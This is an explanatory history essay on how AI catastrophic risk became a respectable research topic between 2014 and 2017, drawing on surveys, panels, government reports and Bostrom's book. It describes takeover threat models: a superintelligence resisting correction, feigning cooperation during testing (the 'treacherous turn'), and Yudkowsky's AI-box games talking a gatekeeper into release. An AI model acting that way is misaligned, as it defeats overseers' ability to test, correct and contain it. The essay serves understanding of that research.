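# Why AI risk gained respectability between 2014 and 2017

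## Why was AI risk not respectable before 2014?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The phrase is also used more broadly, for problems ranging from biased software to autonomous weapons. Before 2014, most AI researchers regarded AI risk in the narrow sense as a fringe worry. By the end of 2017 it had grants, conference workshops, university centres and well-known signatories. The usual illustration, from a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows how a system could cause a catastrophe without malice if it had a badly specified goal and the means to pursue it. Someone tells a very capable system to make paperclips, and because the instruction doesn't mention people, the system turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including what people need to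 stay alive. Capping the number may not help. In a version that Wilks (2019) retells and finds implausible in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a system told to make a fixed number uses up endless resources rechecking its count.

Two further claims turn the paperclip story into an argument. The first, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008, is that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. The second is that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human ability in an "intelligence explosion". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's fear, in its simplest form, as the evolutionary one that a smarter competitor will outmatch humanity. Bostrom himself compares the situation to that of people and gorillas.

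The word "respectability" can refer to permission, resources or agreement. A subject has permission when researchers can raise it without losing standing among their colleagues. Resources are jobs, grants and places to publish. Agreement means that experts think the danger is serious. A subject can have one of these without the others. A rich donor can pay for research that most of a field finds silly, and a professional society can hold a meeting about a danger and conclude that it is small. Both happened with AI risk before 2014.

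### Early warnings from eminent people

The idea was old by 2014, and some of its early advocates were eminent scientists. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid out the theory of the computer, spoke about it twice around 1951. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to a Manchester discussion group, Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which BBC radio broadcast in May 1951 and again in July, he said that even if people could switch the machines off at strategic moments, they would "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

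A national audience heard the worry more than sixty years before it became respectable, but Turing raised it only as an aside. He used the broadcast mainly to defend the view that one could reasonably call a digital computer a brain. There was also no field of AI to persuade yet, since the name dates from a 1956 workshop, two years after his death.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), came closer to the modern form of the problem in a 1960 article on automation. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a passage by Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who say Wiener had clearly stated the danger of deploying an optimising process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Newspaper readers got a cruder message, as in the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", from a clipping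 reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

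Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often dropped the proviso. They also dropped the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Anyone who read the whole paper would have found a recommendation to hurry, along with a theory of how the brain works. In a second paper, in 1970, Good proposed an association to discuss what such machines would mean, but nobody took up the proposal. By 1998 Good had turned pessimistic. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, he wrote that "survival" in the first paper's opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover. Nobody read the note aloud, and Barrat found it among Good's papers after Good died.

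Bill Joy's warning in 2000 was much more prominent. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a major computer company, and he published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time by about 2030. That seemed to him enough to build an intelligent robot, and robots that copy themselves would then be a small step away. The essay treated robotics as one of three dangers, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). All three could produce things that copy themselves, which could let a single mistake spread without limit.

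The response suggests that a famous endorser is not enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimistic predictions had alarmed Joy, wrote in a reply otherwise disagreeing with him that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn attention because of Joy's credibility (Kurzweil 2000). Joy got attention but little more, probably in part because his essay gave AI researchers nothing to work on. He spread the worry over three technologies, said little about how an AI system's goals might go wrong, and described himself as "more a computer architect than a scientist". He also quoted at length, with some approval, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology.

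AI researchers gave their own collective answer in 2009, through a panel on long-term AI futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, had convened the panel in 2008, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site chosen partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to deal with the risks of altering genes.

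One of the panel's three groups considered loss of control. The interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), presents the subject as a concern of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. It records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. It advises researchers to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention back to nearer problems such as privacy and legal liability. The report mentions a rationale for the scientists' comfort but doesn't explain it. It comes closest when it remarks that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to think the danger is distant rather than unlikely.

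The panel did not dismiss the concerns entirely, though. It also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion". In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described the mood as favouring careful study without high urgency, and recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Little came of the panel quickly. Its report was still an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a volume of essays reprinted it in 2012. The panel's clearest descendant is a long-running study of AI's effects on society, which Horvitz (2014) traces back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel made loss of control a little more respectable as a topic, since the society's president could put it on an official agenda, but it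 did not endorse the warnings.

### Where the stigma came from

High expectations for AI had several times been followed by disappointment and funding cuts, known as AI winters, so researchers had good reason to be wary of large claims about their subject. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) argues that this history is the main reason they ignored the danger. By 2012, in Krueger's account, most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as driving. Researchers who thought it naive to expect human-level AI had little reason to worry about controlling it. People still remembered this history when Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and one of the views he set out to test was that repeated over-hype in the past should lower expectations now.

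Krueger is an AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, so this diagnosis isn't neutral. Before 2012, Krueger already knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but admits assuming that the experts must have good reasons for being calm. A newcomer who made the same assumption and then read the AAAI report would have found confirmation that the experts were calm but no explanation of why.

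The best evidence that researchers feared for their funding dates from 1972. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct a meeting that year at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, nearly all from AI research and the computer industry, discussed the social implications of their work. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, organised it. Participants were asked in a questionnaire whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines. The written outline of the meeting lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" among the dangers, and suggests research on programs that can understand other programs as a remedy.

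The group at the conference put the work off, signing a conclusion that more time was needed for machine intelligence to develop. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, held that it was "too early to speculate". Meanwhile, as Michie knew, the mathematician James Lighthill was finishing a review for the British government that recommended moving money away from building robots and singled out Michie's research for criticism. Over the same months, the plan for the conference changed. The early version dealt only with threats, under a title about the "social responsibility" of researchers, while the final version used the phrase "social implications" and gave benefits about as much room as dangers. Michie tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

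Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", but that may not be true of everyone present. McCarthy seems to have believed sincerely that better AI would make the consequences easier to understand, and Powell says only that the Lighthill review might have influenced Michie's change of plan. The timing makes fear of losing funding a plausible part of the explanation for 1972. There is no comparable archive for the 2000s, and the claim that AI researchers kept quiet then to protect their grants rests mostly on inference from the earlier period.

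Science fiction also made AI risk less respectable, because the resemblance let people dismiss the argument without examining it. Stories of machines turning on their makers go back at least to the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and by the time of *The Terminator* in 1984 the plot was familiar. In 1965 Good had already felt he had to call his remarks "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Joy admitted that he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. As late as 2019, Wilks, a veteran AI researcher, still likened Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the story of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Wilks also had substantive objections that didn't depend on the comparison, asking why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed and why there would be only one.

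AI risk also lacked respectability because of who argued for it. From 2000 the most persistent advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university post, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July. The institute originally aimed to build a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later emphasized reducing danger. It had close ties to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Yudkowsky's early attempts to persuade people included the "AI box" experiments, role-playing games in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. In the first three, between 2002 and 2005, the gatekeeper gave in. None of this resembled the evidence that computer scientists were used to. The usual test, according to Wilks,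 is to ask first whether whoever wrote a frightening article on AI knows anything about the technology.

Krueger complains that ignorance was held only against outsiders, though the AI researchers who called them ignorant often didn't know their arguments. Lack of credentials can't fully explain why AI risk wasn't respectable, since Turing, Wiener and Good had excellent credentials and also failed to make it so. People with technical standing had mostly mentioned the problem in passing, before anyone had organised around it, and those who later did so had little standing in AI. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but it was in philosophy, which was not enough to establish his standing with computer scientists.

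### The organisations that existed by 2013

A small group of organisations had nonetheless formed by 2013. The oldest was the Singularity Institute, which by then aimed, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It sold its name and its annual Singularity Summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future more generally. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, was just starting. The *Timeline of AI safety* names the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the key early funders. The subject therefore had some resources and an association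 with two of Britain's best-known universities, but most AI researchers remained unconvinced.

### Main events, 2014–2017

- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2014:** The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, begins work.
- **2014:** Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking speak publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.
- **January 2015:** FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico and issues an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".
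- **2015:** The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is founded at Cambridge.
- **2015:** Musk, Sam Altman and others found the research laboratory OpenAI.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus of its grants.
- **April 2016:** The journal *Nature* warns that self-improving machines could escape human control.
- **2016:** AI researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
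- **2016:** The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley.
- **2016:** Technology companies form the Partnership on AI.
- **January 2017:** FLI holds a conference at Asilomar, which produces the Asilomar AI Principles.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.
- **2017:** Mark Zuckerberg publicly dismisses warnings about AI, while Musk continues to make them.

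## What had changed by the end of 2017, and among whom?

The press, AI researchers, universities and governments were all more willing to consider AI risk at the end of 2017 than in 2013, though some had changed much more than others. The order in which they changed helps test the explanations, since a book published in 2014 can't have caused a change that began in 2009.

### The press

Press coverage changed first. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured it by searching every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI's future and marked which hopes and fears it raised,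 using a list that the work of Horvitz's 2009 AAAI panel had helped to shape. One of the fears was loss of control, with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

The share of articles mentioning AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and began a steep climb in late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But by the end of the period, the proportion of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

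Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why coverage rose when it did, but they note that the rise followed a revival of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and a front-page story about the 2009 panel. They quote a 2009 passage, apparently from the same story, that describes computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress and debating whether to limit some research. The panel had instead hoped to reassure the public.

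The figures for loss of control are shaky. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. A mark also showed only that the fear came up, so an article ridiculing it counted the same as one endorsing it. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI. Mentions of loss of control became more common there too, which makes the trend more believable, although Reddit's users were presumably reading the same news.

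Stories about AI as a threat to human existence seem to have surged later than coverage of AI generally. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014, attributed the media's "buzzing" with the idea to recent comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's new book. General coverage of AI had already been rising for five years, so neither the book nor the famous endorsers can have started that rise. They could well have started the surge of interest in extinction, but the New York Times figures are too sparse to settle the matter.

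### AI researchers

Some computer scientists thought the danger was real long before 2014. In the early 1970s Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes Michie's poll as a forerunner of its own. The later poll is the best baseline for opinion before the change, because Müller and Bostrom conducted it in 2012 and 2013, although the full results appeared only in 2016. They approached 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies (31%). Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to run, one on the philosophy of AI and the other mainly on "artificial general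 intelligence", the attempt to build machines with the breadth of human ability. The third was a Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Respondents had to assume that a machine would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%. That figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the general-intelligence conference supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave existential catastrophe alone 24%. The most-cited researchers gave it 8%, and the two bad outcomes together 21%, but only 29 of them answered.

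People who thought the subject foolish may also have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that even writing such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other non-respondents were more sceptical, they pressed 28 of them by personal email, but only three responded, which is too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom had also stated in the invitation that the answers were for Bostrom's forthcoming book, which is unlikely to have encouraged sceptics to reply.

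Even with these problems, the survey is strong evidence that not everyone prominent in AI thought the danger was imaginary before 2014. At least a couple of dozen highly cited researchers were willing to estimate the risk anonymously, and their estimates weren't close to zero.

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the next large survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, NIPS and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than the earlier survey had, as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their question about outcomes was otherwise similar to the earlier one.

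| Long-run effect on humanity | Müller and Bostrom, all groups (mean) | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited (mean) | Grace and colleagues (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 25% |
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 5% |

The last column does not establish that concern fell, because a few very worried respondents can raise a mean without moving the median, and the two teams asked different people about different machines. The figures don't suggest that researchers became more worried between 2012 and 2016, but they don't rule it out either.

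Grace and colleagues also showed researchers an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a popular AI textbook, about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11% thought the problem wasn't real. But only 5% ranked it among the most important problems in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. A charitable reading on the blog Slate Star Codex is that researchers thought machines' goals could plausibly cause trouble but saw little point in working on the problem yet.

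In the survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to put more emphasis on research to minimise AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. This was the most favourable answer about safety research, but the wording was broad enough to include faults in present-day systems. Respondents were more sceptical of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Half thought it more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct. Many apparently accepted that advanced AI could go wrong without accepting that it would far surpass people within a couple of years.

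The invitation to this survey didn't mention its subject, which should have limited self-selection by enthusiasts and opponents. Respondents were somewhat junior to non-respondents, averaging about 2,700 citations against 4,500. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the percentages are based on fewer than 352 answers. The surveyors weren't neutral, since three of the five had posts at FHI, and FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy all supported the work.

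### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

A much smaller poll caused more argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had taken part in the 2009 panel, wanted to know what senior researchers thought of Bostrom's claims. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent a single anonymous question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 answered. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

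Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that the 92.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never" therefore could not regard superintelligence as a threat.

Stuart Russell was among the 92.5%. He had answered "more than 25 years" but was worried all the same. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe objected that the poll had not asked about a threat to humanity. Bostrom was worried too, although he thought other experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates, and his book didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic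 risks of climate change. They added that one could just as easily have reported the same results as 75% of experts thinking superintelligence inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll showed, since a guess about when superintelligence will arrive isn't an opinion about whether it will be dangerous. But their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They cited Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited researchers, where more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people in that group replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. Etzioni's sample was nearly three times as large, and a quarter of it ruled out superintelligence altogether.

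Etzioni disagreed with Dafoe and Russell mainly about whether a danger several decades away deserves attention now. He told the website Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years, but that the matter wasn't urgent. Dafoe and Russell thought it was important to start well in advance, because deploying a superintelligent system might be irreversible. On the whole, the machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year leaned towards Russell's view that the problem was real, but also towards Etzioni's view that working on it wasn't yet urgent.

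The tone of the exchange is also evidence that it had become more acceptable to take AI risk seriously, regardless of when the fellows expected superintelligence. Etzioni's article had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for using the quotation, having already apologised to Bostrom by email. He also agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. A leading sceptic now felt obliged to engage with Bostrom's arguments, and a leading AI researcher defended him in public.

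AAAI itself changed its position in one respect. When the White House asked for comments on AI policy in the summer of 2016, Stephen Smith replied for the society, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces part of his reply. Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, which is close to what the 2009 panel had concluded. The change was that he also asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", arguing that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another large professional society, complained that the media featured the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". It thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

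Companies were divided as well. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI recommended public funding for research on systems that learn what their users want. Alex Kozak of X (formerly Google X) endorsed the research topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems. But the US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of what AI is.

### Universities

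Universities changed mainly in 2015 and 2016. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the new centres at Cambridge and Berkeley to those years. Unlike the older institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, these centres focused specifically on AI. Russell taught computer science at Berkeley, so outsiders could no longer describe the subject as only for philosophers.

Technical work was appearing too. Bostrom told the White House that FHI had worked with Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, on how to keep a learning system from resisting human interruption. In June 2016 Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted a public workshop in Pittsburgh on AI "technology, safety, and control".

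A new centre is good evidence that a university will lend its name to a subject and accept money for it, but poor evidence of what the rest of the computer science department thinks. The community was still small, as Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI told British MPs in testimony quoted in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The centres also invited sceptics. In June 2015 Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who described the abilities of existing AI as "specialised tricks", lectured at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on whether human-level AI was "looming or illusory".

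### Governments

The Pittsburgh workshop was one of five that the White House ran with universities and other bodies between May and July 2016. More than 2,000 people attended them in person, and the request for written comments drew 161 responses. The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October.

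The council discussed superintelligence directly. It described an intelligence explosion and a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of their machines and at worst become extinct, and it cited recent statements by "influential industry leaders" as a reason for the attention to superintelligence. But it judged that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought that general AI was at least decades away, and that it was far from certain that explosive growth in intelligence was likely or even possible.

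The council mainly argued that the right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears are justified. It said governments should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which it could recommend without deciding whether the danger was real. It thought prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but did not want that concern to drive policy. Most of what it wrote about safety was about nearer problems, such as how a system that works in a laboratory will perform in the unpredictable world outside.

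People on opposite sides were pleased. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research. Etzioni wrote that it had partly allayed the worry about how the media were presenting Bostrom's work. Both reactions make sense, since the council had given the subject a place in official policy while agreeing with the sceptics about its urgency. President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired*. He described general AI as "a reasonably long way away" and put more weight on near-term security, but saw some prudence in watching for signs of its approach.

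In Britain, the Commons committee published its report on the same day. The committee's members were MPs who scrutinise the government, so its views were not official policy. It had begun its inquiry after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee quoted a warning by Hawking, Russell and two other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". It also cited FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as examples of Britain's intellectual leadership.

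The committee's chapter on "safety and control" mostly covered how to check that a system works as intended, explain its decisions, and keep bias out of it. The closest it came to discussing loss of control was a mention of a "kill switch" that Google DeepMind and Oxford researchers were reportedly developing. The committee asked for a standing commission on AI. In a statement published in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, the committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, said it was too soon for sector-wide rules but that careful scrutiny should begin at once.

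| Audience | When it changed | Permission | Resources | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | AI coverage from late 2009; stories about extinction in 2014 | Yes | More space in print | No clear change; coverage of AI stayed mostly optimistic |
| AI researchers | Between 2009 and 2016 | Yes | Some, with calls for more | Partial by 2012–13; no measured rise |
| Universities | Mainly 2015–16 | Yes | Yes, through new centres | Not measured |
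| Governments | 2016 | Yes | Little beyond advice to fund research | No, on urgency |

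## Did Bostrom's book make the subject respectable?

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. In *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), Quillette's reviewer rejected many of Bostrom's premises but still thought that no other book had done as much to move AI safety from "silly" to "serious". Bostrom's book may have done this by making a better argument than earlier writers had, or by putting an Oxford professor's name on an existing argument.

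### How the argument runs

Bostrom wanted to refute what he called the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. To do so, he only had to show that a catastrophe was plausible enough to justify work now, not that it was near. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged that Bostrom had succeeded.

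Bostrom's argument starts with a cautious forecast, drawing on surveys of experts, that human-level machine intelligence had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much sooner or later. Superintelligence could conceivably come by other routes, for example simulating a human brain on a computer or enhancing people genetically, but he thought AI the most plausible because people can copy and edit software and run it on bigger machines.

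He then asked how quickly a human-level system might become a superintelligent one, and offered a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first the developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort behind the next. Intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant while effort grows in proportion to intelligence, but only at a steady rate if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort. Bostrom didn't rule out a slow rise, but thought a fast or moderate one a serious possibility. One project might then gain what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead over its rivals large enough to let it impose its goals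 on the whole world.

Bostrom makes two further claims about those goals. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is essentially Omohundro's claim that self-protection and resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom also lists keeping the final goal unchanged and becoming more intelligent as useful subgoals. Neither thesis is very alarming alone, because a machine that gathers resources could still care about people. Together they imply that a superintelligence would compete with people for resources and resist correction unless its designers had given it the right goal.

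Much of the rest of the book is about why that is hard. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, a system told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins with heroin drips. Limiting a machine to answering questions might not help, since it could need to act on the world to find the answers. Good behaviour during testing wouldn't prove much either, because a weak system might cooperate only while that served its goal, then stop once it was strong enough (a "treacherous turn").

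These chapters were probably a large part of why the book persuaded people. Most people, when they first hear about AI risk, think of a quick solution, such as switching the machine off or keeping it in a box. Bostrom patiently worked through such solutions and explained what could go wrong with each. He also admitted considerable doubt. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes his remark that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", to which Bostrom attached the endnote "I don't know which ones."

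The critics Brundage discusses mostly attacked Bostrom's argument about speed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. If so, there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which weakens the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's formula. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise sharply. Computers might then end up about as clever as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

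These are good objections to the idea of a rapid takeover by one machine, and Brundage agreed that Bostrom hadn't settled the matter. But none shows that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would be safe, and defending the null hypothesis requires showing something closer to that.

### Old ideas in a new form

Little of this was new in 2014. The intelligence explosion was Good's idea, and instrumental convergence was largely Omohundro's. The comparison that makes a fast rise feel plausible came from Yudkowsky. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein seems enormous to people, but it may be tiny beside the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so a machine could cross the human range almost before anyone noticed.

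Some of the old ideas were Bostrom's own. He wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, when his readers were mainly other transhumanists. Around 2009 he was working on a general book about threats to human existence, with chapters on biotechnology and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until he moved it into its own file, which became *Superintelligence*. Khatchadourian concludes that Bostrom was applying the standards of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life, and didn't intend a work of "deep originality".

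That was still a real contribution. Before the book, as Brundage points out, anyone curious about the subject had to rely on conference papers, sprawling edited volumes and journalism such as James Barrat's 2013 book. He found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of these. Brundage joined FHI in 2016, almost two years after submitting the review. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study written to demonstrate the university's influence for Britain's national assessment of research, went further and claimed that the book had developed many of the field's core concepts. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* divides the credit for much of the early work between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That seems fairer, although MIRI was not neutral about Yudkowsky, its co-founder.

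### Did the book work by lending credentials?

If the ideas were old, perhaps Bostrom's position made the difference. A fan of the book argues this most bluntly in an essay on the website Doof Media. For a decade, the essayist says, the leading voice on AI safety was Yudkowsky, whom critics could dismiss as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. Then Bostrom, an Oxford professor, published much the same ideas, and serious people could discuss them. On this view, the book's whole purpose was to give the subject credibility. The essayist thinks this also explains the long passage on Hanson's imagined society of simulated human minds, which fits awkwardly with Bostrom's main argument but drew on the reputation of an established professor.

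Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes Bostrom's book as having served for some years as an "artifact", an object whose existence proved that the topic was worth a serious person's time, whatever the book said. The review is one enthusiast's opinion, and it gives no evidence for its list of people the book influenced. But Bostrom himself thought the subject had a reputation problem. He told Khatchadourian that it had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics had stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Khatchadourian thinks that, if Bostrom hadn't organised these ideas, they might have stayed in the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" where they began.

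The credentials can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bostrom had already been running FHI for nine years by 2014. If the university's name had been enough, AI risk should have become respectable years earlier.

Yudkowsky's ideas had also already received an endorsement that ought to have counted for more with computer scientists than a philosopher's. The 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, which Stuart Russell co-wrote, discusses the intelligence explosion and cites Yudkowsky prominently. Yet MIRI still had papers rejected afterwards, more than once with the comment that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange. Bostrom's bestseller, though, was harder to overlook than a few paragraphs in a very long textbook.

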